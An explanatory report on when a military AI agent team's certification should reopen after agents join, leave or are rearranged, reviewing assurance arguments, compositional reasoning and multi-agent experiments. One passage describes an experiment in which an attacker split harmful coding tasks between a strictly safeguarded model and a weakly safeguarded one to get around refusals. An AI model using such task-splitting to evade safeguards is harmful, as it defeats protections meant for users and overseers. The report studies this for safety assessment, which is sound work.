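# Reopening system-level assurance when a military AI team gains, loses or rearranges agents

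## The proposed rule and the systems it would cover

An AI agent is an AI model with memory, tools and a control loop that let it pursue a task over several steps. Armed forces have begun to combine agents into teams whose members divide a task, pass work to one another and give the result to a commander. Before a team enters service, someone has to test it and decide that people may rely on it. This report calls that decision certification, although its legal name may be approval, accreditation or authorization.

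Teams of software agents are easy to rearrange, and a team's certification may no longer hold after an agent joins, leaves or moves. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) proposes that a change in a team's membership or structure should reopen the assurance of the whole team. Certifying only the new agent would not be enough. The paper concerns command and control, the exercise of a commander's authority over assigned forces. Nobody is known to have tried the rule in the field.

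### A planning team and two ways to change it

Richard and colleagues describe five invented scenarios, one of which involves a planning team. Commanders give the system a campaign objective. An orchestrator (the agent or program that coordinates the work) splits the task among three subagents. One models supply, another strike options, and the third what intelligence the force needs to collect. The orchestrator then merges their outputs into complete courses of action. Planning runs over an extended cycle, and the system keeps its history between sessions, so earlier options shape later ones. When the adversary moves, the weather changes or a new intelligence assessment arrives, the system reorders its priorities without waiting for instructions.

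A plan can fail even when each subagent does its job well. For example, the supply agent might assume that a brigade stays near the port until day five, while the strike agent has it inland on day three. Each output is valid on its own, and the contradiction appears only when the orchestrator combines them, so testing either agent alone would miss it. In a human headquarters, conversations between the supply and strike planners served as a check. Richard and colleagues point out that this check disappears when the orchestrator takes over the coordination.

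Suppose the headquarters adds a fourth subagent, which models enemy air defences. This is a roster change, meaning that an agent joins, leaves or is replaced. The three original subagents run as before, but the orchestrator has to split the objective four ways and reconcile four outputs, so it may start sending the strike agent different instructions.

A structure change keeps the same agents but alters who reports to whom, who talks to whom or who may do what. For example, the headquarters might let the strike agent query the supply agent directly instead of sending every message through the orchestrator. An inventory of the team would look the same, but the orchestrator would no longer see everything that shapes the strike options.

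Some roster changes also matter politically. In the coalition scenario, each allied nation's system works as a subagent under a shared orchestrator. A nation that joins brings its own rules of engagement, classification rules and chain of authorization. Richard and colleagues observe that the certified inventory is out of date as soon as a nation joins, and that the old system boundary also marked what each nation was answerable for.

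### What a change does to the assurance case

A certification of the planning team would rest on an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument. Claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use. Evidence consists of testers' observations of the system that are relevant to those claims. The argument is the reasoning for why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in service.

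For the planning team, a claim might be that its courses of action are feasible in supply, strike and collection at once, for a given theatre and force size. The evidence might be experienced staff officers' scores of the team's output on two hundred planning problems. The argument would have to explain why a commander can use those scores to judge the next real plan.

Richard and colleagues think that this last part, the inference from test results to claims, is the weak point for systems made of agents. Missing evidence is obvious, but a programme with claims and plenty of test results looks finished even if nobody has examined whether the results support the claims. That inference depends on how well the article (the thing under test), the test conditions, the sampled points and the measures each correspond to operational reality.

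Once the air-defence agent is added, the team in use is no longer the team that was tested. The claim to be supported is the same, since the commander still needs feasible plans. The scores from the two hundred exercises remain true of the three-agent team that produced them, but the headquarters has lost its reason for applying them to the four-agent team.

Testing the air-defence agent thoroughly on its own would not be enough to repair the damage, because it would produce good evidence only about a single agent receiving inputs that a tester wrote. To apply this evidence to the team, the headquarters would also have to argue that an agent's behaviour in isolation is a reliable guide to its behaviour among the others, and that the behaviour of the whole follows from its parts. Richard and colleagues call this assumption composability and hold that teams of agents weaken it, mainly because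 one agent's freely generated output becomes the next agent's input.

A broken assurance argument does not always require a full retest, though. The assurance case needs a new argument, which could sometimes be short. If the headquarters could show that the orchestrator consults the air-defence agent only on a narrow class of problems and treats all others exactly as before, most of the old scores would still apply. The rule matters because it places the burden of proof on those who want to keep relying on the old certification, which is not sufficient until someone supplies the new argument.

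Testers collect data and evaluators judge it against criteria, but the decision to field a system usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation, which weighs the results against operational need, cost and schedule. Richard and colleagues leave that authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the proposed rule, a commander at war could still use a changed team whose assurance case has a gap, but could not treat the gap as closed.

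### The rule and its source

Richard and colleagues state the rule in three sentences under the heading "Reopening of system-level assurance after roster or structure changes". They attribute the justification to an earlier report and add that certifiers may not rely on a fresh certificate covering only the new agent as evidence about the team it has joined. They also cite Knack and colleagues (2025), who recommend documenting a whole AI system in a "system card" because a single system may contain several interacting models.

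The heading states the trigger and the consequence, and one sentence rules out one remedy. Richard and colleagues do not specify who reopens the case, how much testing closes it, or whether the team must stop work in the meantime. "Reopening" could mean that permission lapses, or only that the case must be reviewed while the team keeps running, and the difference matters greatly to a headquarters in the middle of a campaign. The passage also sets no lower limit on what counts as a change. Richard and colleagues' general description of agentic systems includes orchestrators that delegate to further instances of themselves. If the orchestrator starts a second copy of the strike agent for an hour, it is unclear whether the roster has changed, and a literal reading would reopen the case several times a day.

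Richard and colleagues also suggest a companion trigger, under which a measured change in how the agents interact could reopen accreditation even if nobody has altered the team. This would cover cases that the roster rule misses, such as a team whose accumulated memory has gradually shifted its behaviour. But they acknowledge that it depends on thresholds no one has validated. The roster rule needs no threshold, only knowledge that the team has changed, which makes it simpler to apply but much blunter.

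The justification for the rule comes from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared with Australian government support. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model that drives most current agents.) Richard and colleagues quote the report's central premise, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They also write that the report justifies "this governance rule", which could leave readers thinking that the rule originated there.

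Reid and colleagues supply the premise for the rule, and they conclude from it that practitioners must analyse the system as a whole instead of its agents in isolation. Their stated scope is limited to identifying and analysing risks. It excludes deciding whether a risk is acceptable and what to do about it, so it also excludes a rule about when a certification reopens.

In a footnote to their discussion of failure modes, they do warn that a software update, such as a new model version, can fundamentally alter the behaviour of a multi-agent system, and they call for re-testing any updated agent. Taken literally, this prescribes a test of the agent for a problem in the team, which is the remedy that Richard and colleagues reject. The footnote may only be loosely worded, but either way it is no precedent for the rule.

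The setting also differs, because Reid and colleagues write for organisations in general, with examples from supply chains, retail and fraud detection. They assume that one organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed, and they set adversarial situations aside. One arrangement they describe, a central orchestrator with specialised delegates, closely matches the planning team, but a coalition headquarters under attack fits neither assumption. The premise that a team of sound agents can fail is unlikely to be weaker there, since an enemy who tampers with messages between agents adds ways for the team to fail, but that is an inference beyond what they studied.

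The premise alone also does not establish the rule. It says that safe members do not guarantee a safe team. It does not follow that a team that has passed its tests will probably become unsafe when one member changes, and Reid and colleagues themselves note that additional agents can sometimes correct a single agent's errors, for instance by voting. The rule needs the further claim that certifiers cannot tell in advance which changes are harmless, or that being wrong is worse than testing again. Both claims are plausible in targeting or campaign planning, but each needs its own evidence.

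### How Richard and colleagues worked

Richard and colleagues based their conclusions on an analysis of the assumptions behind test methods. They screened 26 documents on the testing, assurance or certification of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly published by defence ministries, test agencies and advisory bodies, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They counted a practice only if the source made clear what it examines, at which stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. The practices covered eight dimensions, including robustness, security and human-machine teaming, and ranged from single-component tests through integration testing to monitoring in service.

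Richard and colleagues then recorded the assumptions each method relies on about the thing being tested, keeping only those that the method's description stated or directly implied. The eight that remained concern whether testers can specify the system in advance, whether it stays stable, whether findings about its components carry over to the whole, and whether a human can supervise it. The researchers compared these assumptions with seven properties of agentic systems, such as persistent memory and delegation, and concluded that the properties weaken all eight.

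The last part of the work was a further search for methods that might restore the lost confidence. A governance mechanism was meant to handle any uncertainty that tests could not resolve. The reopening rule comes from this part of the work, along with suggestions for testing assembled teams under varied designs and deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses.

Richard and colleagues supplemented their reading with about a dozen expert interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, in July and August 2026. They chose the interviewees through personal relationships, from operational testing, defence acquisition, AI evaluation and military AI policy. The questions covered re-accreditation of systems in service, which bears directly on the rule, but the passage containing the rule cites no interview. The paper also gives no count of interviewees who would support such a requirement.

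This is a reasonable way to find weak points in the reasoning behind existing tests, but it cannot show how often a changed team fails. Richard and colleagues state that they inferred the strain on test methods from the properties of the systems and the descriptions of the methods, without empirical testing. Their sources are public and come mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. Classified programmes may already deal with the gaps they identify, and so may informal practice, which published frameworks record poorly. Their example is continuous authorization, under which ongoing checks maintain a system's permission to run. This method would also miss a unit that already retests its agent teams after every change but has never written about it.

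### Agent Network and the pace of change

The paper opens with Agent Network, a programme that the US Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) launched on 25 June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the programme's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The contractors include Palantir, whose software underpins the Maven Smart System for command and control, and Lumbra, which provides technology for orchestrating agents. The department stresses that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

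The project is one of seven that the department unveiled in January, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The Pentagon's AI site, AI.mil, describes it as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The planning scenario is therefore close to what the department says it wants, though the design of Agent Network is not public.

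In its announcement, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but the release does not mention what happens to test results when the set of agents changes. The set seems likely to change, because MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported that officials want to offer agents through a common network so that units need not build stand-alone tools. The roster of such a network would change routinely as suppliers and commands kept adding agents. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that people had many opportunities to build their own agents, but that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

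There appears to be no further news coverage of Agent Network from September to early December 2026, so it is unclear whether its testing has gone as promised. Related programmes give a better idea of how quickly agent teams change.

Army Cyber Command is the clearest case. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes an effort that began in April with agents for a handful of roles, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. By October the command had mapped out, though not necessarily fielded, an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that staff watch the agents daily, retrain them where necessary and gradually widen what they may do alone, with a human in the loop for all work at present. New roles count as roster changes and wider permissions as structure changes. Retraining is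 harder to classify because the agent keeps its name and place while its behaviour changes. The command's safeguard is daily human checking rather than reopening a certification. Under a strict reading of the rule, these checks would not be a substitute unless they covered the team's combined output.

Change can come even faster in wartime. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command about Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) summarises the interview. Specialists on the operations floor built about 33 applications in the first two weeks, more than two a day, and aimed to deliver each first version within 24 hours. They worked inside Maven with a Palantir product that orchestrates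 and retrains agents. About half of the tools remain in use, so tools were removed as well as added. The figures come from one official and have not been independently confirmed, and many of the tools may have been simple programs with no part in any agent team. Even so, the command could not have followed a rule that required weeks of testing for each addition.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who said Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. That same month, the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that an authority to operate, the permission a system needs before it can run on the department's networks, can take up to 18 months, and that the process is under review to make it faster (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). An authority to operate does not assess whether a team of agents plans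 well, and reassessing a changed team need not take nearly as long. But if reopening sent each changed team through a process of that length, approval of the additions Transportation Command made in two weeks would not have finished until after the war, and units would have a strong reason not to report changes.

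## Why certificates for single agents may not add up

A rule requiring much less work would let a command certify each agent once and then combine certified agents freely. Transportation Command could have kept up its wartime pace under such a rule. Whether the rule would be safe depends on how much a test of one agent reveals about a team. Conventional engineering has a method for reasoning from the parts to the whole system, but it requires conditions that teams of agents often don't meet.

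### What staged testing takes for granted

Engineers usually test a complex system in stages. They test the parts, join a few of them, test the joins, and then test the whole. This saves effort because testers can rely on the results of earlier stages and examine only what the latest joining has introduced. For example, they don't need to retest every valve in an engine after fitting it to a ship.

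This inheritance depends on the assumption of composability, which Richard and colleagues question. The assumption is that an agent behaves in the team much as it did alone, and that the team's behaviour follows from its agents and their specified interactions.

Both conditions depend on the interface between parts. In conventional equipment, designers fix the interface in advance. A radar might report each contact as a set of fields with known units and permitted ranges, so testers can generate realistic messages for the next computer without using the radar. In a team of agents, the upstream agent writes its message while the system is running, often in ordinary language, and the downstream agent has to interpret it.

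An agent may behave differently in the team because its inputs differ from the ones the tester wrote. The tester might have sent the supply agent short, orderly requests, whereas the orchestrator sends long paragraphs that include text left over from earlier sessions. Reid and colleagues warn that small changes in phrasing or even spelling can dramatically alter how an LLM agent performs. Accumulated memory adds to the problem, and if the agents share a memory, one bad entry can change how all of them behave.

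Free text also makes it hard to derive the team's behaviour from that of its parts. Doing so requires knowing how the agents affect one another, and those connections form as the system runs. The orchestrator might consult the collection agent twice on one problem and not at all on the next. A design document can record that the two exchange text, but this places almost no limit on what they exchange.

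In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) call the same difficulty a "decomposition mismatch". In a simplified account of classical testing, component evidence and a bounded set of integration tests support claims about the whole system. Agentic systems, however, often fail because of how planner, memory, tools, users and other agents interact. A single agent can contain both a planner and a memory, so even its certificate covers several interacting parts, and a new memory module could undermine that certificate.

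Mirto and colleagues drew on 262 papers, but their survey cannot establish how well founded the concern is. They classified and counted the papers without assessing the quality of the evidence, and they constructed their own case studies as illustrations.

### Guarantees with conditions attached

In assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from computer science, a certificate pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. The guarantee holds only while the inputs meet the assumption. Once they stop meeting it, nobody can rely on the certificate, even if the component itself has not changed.

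Engineers can chain such certificates. Suppose the supply agent delivers guarantee G1 whenever assumption A1 holds, and the orchestrator delivers G2 whenever A2 holds. If the supply agent provides the orchestrator's input, the pair will deliver G2 whenever A1 holds, provided that the supply agent's guarantee, G1, implies the orchestrator's assumption, A2.

Now suppose the headquarters installs a different supply agent with its own guarantee, G1*. Someone has to check whether G1* also implies A2. The main logical objection to certifying only the new agent is that neither a test of that agent alone nor the orchestrator's old certificate includes this check.

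Reid and colleagues give an invented example of how such an assumption can fail. During a power cut, one agent manages the grid while another writes public announcements. The grid agent reports that a substation is "now stable", meaning out of immediate danger but too fragile for a full load. The announcement agent takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second, more severe blackout.

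Reid and colleagues' example involves no change of agents, but it can be extended to include one. Suppose the utility had first tested the announcement agent with an older grid agent, which used "stable" only for substations that could carry a full load. The announcement agent's reading of the word would have been correct in every test. That reading would become dangerous when the utility installed the new grid agent, even though the announcement agent's code, model and instructions had not changed.

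Probably nobody would have written that assumption down. In ordinary uses of the method, engineers state assumptions that a program can check, such as a range of permitted values. An agent that reads free text may depend on the vocabulary, completeness and order of the messages it receives. Testers may learn of such a dependency only when it fails.

Loops create a further problem because simply chaining the agents' guarantees would be circular. The orchestrator instructs the supply agent, whose answer shapes the orchestrator's next instruction, so each relies on the other's guarantee. Formal methods can sometimes break the circle by proving that each component keeps its guarantee for one step longer than the other has kept its own. But such a proof needs exact definitions of a step and a guarantee, which are rarely available for a free-text conversation.

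Agents also vary from run to run, so few useful guarantees about them can be absolute. Richard and colleagues describe "behavioral contracts" that set a minimum probability that an agent will comply. These are more realistic, but anyone who chains several of them has to combine the probabilities.

### The arithmetic of three valid plans

Suppose tests show that the supply, strike and collection agents each produce a valid plan 95% of the time. The chance that all three plans are valid depends on whether the agents fail on the same problems. If their failures always coincide, all three plans will be valid 95% of the time. If no two agents ever fail on the same problem, the three 5% failure rates add up, which leaves 85%. If the failures are independent, the chance is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Testers can't tell from three separate scores where in this range the team falls, but they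 could narrow the range by giving all the agents matching problems and comparing their failures.

Even an exact answer would cover only validity by each agent's own standard. A commander needs plans that also fit together, and none of these figures reveals whether they do. In the independent case, if valid plans agree about the brigade's movements nine times out of ten, the team will produce a usable set about 77% of the time. If they agree only half the time, that drops to 43%. Since the agents' separate scores place no limit on how often the plans agree, they are consistent with any success rate for the team from 0 to 95%. (The upper limit also assumes that the orchestrator cannot repair an invalid plan.)

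Replacing an agent with a better one can make the team worse. For example, a new supply agent might score 99% because it keeps the brigade near the port's stores for longer. Its plans would be valid on their own more often, but they would also clash more often with those of a strike agent whose plan requires the brigade to be inland by day three.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends this point from competence to goals. It cites theoretical work showing that capable agents with almost identical objectives can each serve their principal (the person or organisation they act for) faithfully, yet together produce disastrous outcomes. A coalition's joint operation could therefore fail even if every national system followed its own government's wishes perfectly.

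### Adding an agent, and taking one away

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so adding a sixth agent to a team of five raises the number of pairs from 10 to 15. The number of groups of three doubles from 10 to 20, and the total number of groups of two or more rises from 26 to 57. A certificate for the sixth agent alone covers none of the 31 additional groups.

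This count overstates the work, because many possible interactions never happen or do no harm. In the planning team, the subagents communicate only with the orchestrator, so a new subagent adds one direct channel. Its output can still contradict that of any other subagent in the merged plan. Software testers often handle this growth by covering small combinations of factors, assuming that most faults arise when just a few factors coincide. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated that assumption for agentic systems.

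Removing an agent can make a team less safe, even though it leaves fewer interactions, because that agent may have been the one that caught errors. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A procurement agent orders the materials, a planning agent books overtime and a logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. None of them checks the number, and the company commits millions before its managers notice.

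Suppose the manufacturer had also run a fifth agent that compared each forecast with past sales. That agent would probably have stopped the order. If the company later retired it to save money, the other four would still pass their own tests, and the team would have fewer interactions. But procurement relied on receiving plausible forecasts, and the retired agent had ensured that they were plausible.

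Such a loss is harder to foresee when nobody designed the agent as a check. An agent whose official job is to summarise reports might also happen to drop absurd figures. A list of the team's roles would not include this filtering, so a headquarters that replaced the agent with a simple formatting program could lose the check without realising.

### Four pathways to failure

Richard and colleagues describe four pathways that make it hard to verify a team by building up from tests of its components: joint inconsistency, error propagation, configuration and emergence. Joint inconsistency occurs when outputs are each valid but contradict one another, as when they put the brigade in two places.

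A retail example from Reid and colleagues shows that agents' separately sensible decisions can combine badly even when the agents start from the same information. A forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles. The inventory agent places huge orders based on current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Each response would make sense if the other agent did nothing, but together they fill the warehouses with consoles that nobody will buy.

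Propagation begins with an actual mistake, like the misread chart. According to Richard and colleagues, an error gains authority from each agent that relays it. By the time the inflated forecast reached the logistics agent, purchase orders and a factory schedule seemed to confirm it. Agents can also talk one another into an error. Reid and colleagues describe groups that reach a strong consensus on a claim that no member was very confident in at first. They think this is more likely when no agent is assigned to criticise or verify.

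Richard and colleagues argue that whether an error grows or fades depends more on the team's topology, the pattern of connections between its agents, than on the error itself. Part of what they mean by configuration is that these connections can shape a team's results as strongly as the choice of agents. Reid and colleagues likewise judge that a swarm of agents talking freely is more prone to false consensus than a central orchestrator with specialised delegates. If the strike agent is allowed to query the supply agent directly, the planning team becomes slightly more like a swarm, even though every agent stays the same.

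Hammond and colleagues add that small changes to agents or their connections can cause sudden changes in a whole network. But they mostly have much larger networks in mind, such as global trade with many AI buyers and sellers, and a team of four agents may be too small to change in this way. They also make a more modest observation that applies more readily to a headquarters, which is that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to harm globally.

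Emergence is the least certain of the four pathways. Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole that none of its parts shows on its own, and they distinguish new capabilities from new goals. For example, tools that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together design a dangerous compound that none could design alone. But they call discussion of emergence among advanced agents "quite speculative", and they knew of no case of collective agency that posed an obvious risk. They were writing in February 2025, when teams of advanced agents were still rare, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about the larger and more capable teams that came later.

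Combining agents can also defeat their individual safeguards. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which an attacker split harmful tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. When asked to produce vulnerable code, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but the combination succeeded 43% of the time. They treat this as an accumulation of existing abilities, not as emergence. The models are now old, and a hostile user divided the work between them, so the 43% figure does not estimate how often a military team would fail. But the experiment shows that combining models with low individual failure rates can produce a system with a high one.

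### Agents that share one model

When all three plans had to be valid, it helped if the agents failed on the same problems. Shared failures do harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of bad plans. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one bad plan in 400. If they always miss the same plans, the combined miss rate stays at 5%, so the second checker catches nothing extra and its agreement with the first gives false reassurance.

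Sharing an underlying model makes such coincidences more likely. Reid and colleagues call the result monoculture collapse and illustrate it with five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a linguistic pattern that the model misclassifies, and every agent approves the transactions. The system reports high confidence because all five agree. Buying from several suppliers may protect less than it seems to, because different models often have overlapping training data and similar designs.

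Certifying replacements one at a time can miss a loss of independence within the team. A headquarters might swap a mediocre plan-checking agent for a stronger one that runs on the same model as the planners. The new checker would score better in its solo test, but the team could lose its only independent view of the plans. Recording which model each agent uses would show this risk, but not how often the agents fail together.

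Agents that share a model can also change at the same time. A supplier's update to that model could shift the behaviour of half the team, but the roster and reporting lines would stay the same, so under a narrow reading of the proposed rule the update might not reopen assurance. Hammond and colleagues recommend using diverse models and introducing updates gradually, which would at least keep some agents constant while operators watch the others.

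### When component evidence does carry over

Component tests are still useful. Mirto and colleagues say that the established foundations of software testing "remain necessary" for agentic systems. An agent that cannot read charts alone is unlikely to read them well in a team, and testing it alone is cheaper than running a full exercise. Component results also help testers decide where to look. In the manufacturing example, Reid and colleagues would first measure how accurately the forecasting agent extracts numbers from many kinds of chart, then insert the 105,000-unit error into a simulation of the whole team to see how far it spreads.

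Evidence about parts can support firm conclusions about the whole where the interfaces between the parts are typed, bounded and enforced. A typed interface accepts only certain kinds of information, such as a unit, a grid square and a date. A bounded interface limits the permitted values, and an enforced one uses a program to reject anything that breaks the rules.

The planning team could use an interface of this kind to prevent its most obvious contradiction, a plan that puts the brigade in two places on the same day. Each subagent would have to enter the brigade's position for each day in a shared table, a conventional program would reject conflicting entries, and the orchestrator would be able to build plans only from that table. An engineer could establish that no plan would contain this contradiction by examining the table and the program, without knowing which agents were on the team,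 so adding an air-defence agent would give no reason to reopen that particular claim.

Richard and colleagues describe several mechanisms that could support such claims. One is a checker that blocks an unauthorised action at the point where a model's output becomes a command to a tool. Another has engineers formally verify a policy before deployment, and the system then checks each proposed action against it at runtime. Most of the demanding work happens in advance, which would suit a team whose members change often.

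The guarantee covers only the property that engineers can state, though. An entry can have the right format and still give the wrong location for the brigade. Richard and colleagues make the same criticism of checks at handoffs, which catch malformed messages but miss well-formed ones with wrong content. They also note that a mission goal in natural language is less specific than the properties that formal methods can prove. It is much easier to prove that a plan never exceeds the available fuel than that it serves the commander's intent.

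Enforcement can also keep a team safe while making it useless. If the program keeps rejecting a new agent's entries, no forbidden plan will get through, but the team may not produce any plan at all. The proof also fails if agents can bypass the table by sending each other free text that affects the final plan. A structure change might open such a channel and undermine a guarantee that a roster change would have left intact.

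Agents can also do better together than alone. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that a team may cope better with one agent failing than a single-agent system could, and Richard and colleagues point out that flexible collective problem-solving is a main reason for building teams. A changed team could therefore turn out better than its old certificate suggested. Because certificates for single agents may not add up, a prediction about the team made from its parts is open to doubt whether it is favourable or not.

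Theory cannot predict how often a change to the team will cause a serious failure. The premise that safe agents do not guarantee a safe team holds whether one change in ten thousand causes such a failure or one in two does. Reid and colleagues suggest estimating the failure rate in service by multiplying the rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, but the size of that factor is a matter of judgement. A headquarters would often find it hard to justify a full retest after every change if the rate were one in ten thousand, but it would be reckless to skip the retest if the rate were one in two. How serious the failures are matters just as much, since a clumsy plan that a staff officer sends back does far less harm than a strike on the wrong place.

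## Experiments that change the members or structure of AI teams

Researchers can measure how often a change to a team does harm. The ideal experiment to test the reopening rule would start with a team that had passed its tests, then add or replace one agent. Researchers would score that agent by itself and rerun the whole team several times on its old tasks. If the agent's score reliably predicted the team's new results, certifying the agent alone would be enough. None of the experiments below has every part of this design, but together they cover additions, rearrangements, replacements and faulty members.

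### Adding agents to a working team

In *MonoScale*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) enlarged an orchestrator's team from three agents to ten. The original three searched the web, processed documents and wrote code, while most of the added agents specialized in areas such as mathematics, images or multimedia. In the main experiment, every agent worked properly. The team was tested on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that often require tools and several steps.

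The table gives the percentage of questions each team answered correctly. "Unprepared" means that the orchestrator received a description of each new agent but had no experience working with it.

| Orchestrator's model | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, unprepared | 44.8 | 43.6 | 46.1 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, unprepared | 51.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 49.1 |
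| Gemini-3-Pro, unprepared | 60.6 | 65.5 | 52.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, prepared with MonoScale | 44.8 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 55.2 |

With all three unprepared orchestrators, ten agents did slightly worse than three. Qwen3-30B lost only four questions, which is too few to show that the extra agents did harm. The more important finding is that seven more working specialists brought no improvement. Gemini-3-Pro's results varied much more, with its team gaining eight questions when it grew to five agents and then losing 21 when it grew to seven. Anyone who had certified the five-agent team and assumed that two more sound agents could only help would have badly overestimated how the seven-agent team performed.

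Shao and colleagues call this pattern "performance collapse", a phrase that fits Gemini's drop better than Qwen's. They considered full repeats too expensive, so they ran three repeats on a sample of 40 questions, using teams prepared with their method. The standard deviation was between 1.4 and 2.9 points. That much variation could explain Qwen's loss but probably not Gemini's 13-point drop, although the Gemini result still needs to be repeated.

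One of their cases shows how adding an agent can make a team fail at a task it used to do correctly. Asked to identify a species of bird in an online video, the three-agent team found the video's page, and one agent read the accompanying text and correctly answered "rockhopper penguins". In the ten-agent team, the orchestrator asked a search agent for the link and passed it to the new multimedia specialist. The specialist did not receive the text, could not download the video because the website blocked it, and guessed "emperor penguins". Testing the specialist alone might have revealed the download problem, but it could not have revealed that the orchestrator would stop using a method that worked.

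Shao and colleagues' remedy, MonoScale, generates about 50 practice tasks suited to each new agent, and the team attempts each task four times. MonoScale discards tasks the team fails every time and turns the remaining successes and failures into written notes on when the orchestrator should use or avoid the new agent. It does not change the orchestrator's underlying model. The ten-agent Qwen team answered 21 more questions with these notes than without them.

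The notes about failures mattered most. When Shao and colleagues removed them, the ten-agent team's score fell from 55.2% to 40.0%, below the unprepared team's. Replacing only the tailored practice tasks with generic ones lowered the score from 55.2% to 48.5%. The team benefited from learning where the newcomer went wrong in joint work, which supports testing a new agent inside the team it will join.

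Preparing for each new agent cost about $19.50 and usually took 10 to 15 minutes. That would have been fast enough even for Transportation Command's wartime pace of two applications a day. But the procedure teaches an orchestrator and does not certify a team. It also relies on practice tasks whose answers a program can check, and such tasks would be hard to write for a campaign plan.

Shao and colleagues also report a null result that counts against reopening everything after every addition. Before a new agent joined, the orchestrator made plans for answering 100 difficult exam questions, and the team ran those same plans before and after the agent's arrival. It answered 19 questions correctly before and 21 after, so the new agent's presence alone made no detectable difference to the results of plans that did not use it. The orchestrator also never used a new agent when given a written instruction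 not to.

A headquarters could use evidence of this kind to argue that most of its old test scores still apply after it adds the air-defence agent. Shao and colleagues go further and prove that a team's expected performance will not fall as agents join, provided that the orchestrator can always ignore the newcomer and that plans that do not use the newcomer work exactly as well as before. The planning team might fail the second condition, because the air-defence agent could write something into a shared memory that the supply agent later reads.

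A larger team can also become less efficient without becoming less accurate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) compares different-sized teams of agents that build software. The average amount of text each agent had to process fell with each added agent up to about eight, then rose again. This measures efficiency, so it cannot show whether the larger teams wrote worse or less safe software.

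### Changing who talks to whom

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the broadest comparisons of team structures. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The benchmarks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and work at a computer's command line. Each configuration used either a single agent or one of four kinds of team:

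- Independent agents worked separately, and the system combined their outputs.
- Centralised agents worked through an orchestrator.
- Decentralised agents communicated directly with one another.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let agents talk among themselves.

The best structure depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralised teams did best, scoring 9.2% higher than a single agent. On the planning game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These percentages are relative, so an 80.8% gain would raise a score of 40 to about 72.

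Kim and colleagues gave every configuration the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. This isolated the effect of structure, but each agent in a larger team had less computing power. A headquarters that added an agent would probably pay for more computing as well, so it might lose less performance than these teams did.

They also tried to predict results from measured features of the task and the team. Their model identified the best structure for 87% of configurations not used to fit it, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. It was therefore much better at ranking structures than at predicting how well a team would do. The ranking may be enough for an engineer choosing a design, but a certifier needs to know whether the changed team is good enough, and the model cannot replace a test for that.

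Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, kept the model fixed and changed how agents were connected in teams of 4 to 100. The tasks were abstract coordination puzzles. In one, all the agents had to agree on a single value, and only fully connected teams, in which every agent could talk to every other, managed this consistently. In another, agents had to form pairs, and fully connected teams of 50 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 80% for hierarchical teams of the same size.

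Part of that gap may come from the experiment's design. Orogat and colleagues allowed more rounds of messages where information had further to travel, so at this size the hierarchy had 13 rounds and the fully connected team had three. They also ran each arrangement only once, and the largest differences were in teams far larger than a planning team of four. Still, the agents were the same in every arrangement, so certifying each agent individually would not have distinguished the teams that succeeded from those that failed.

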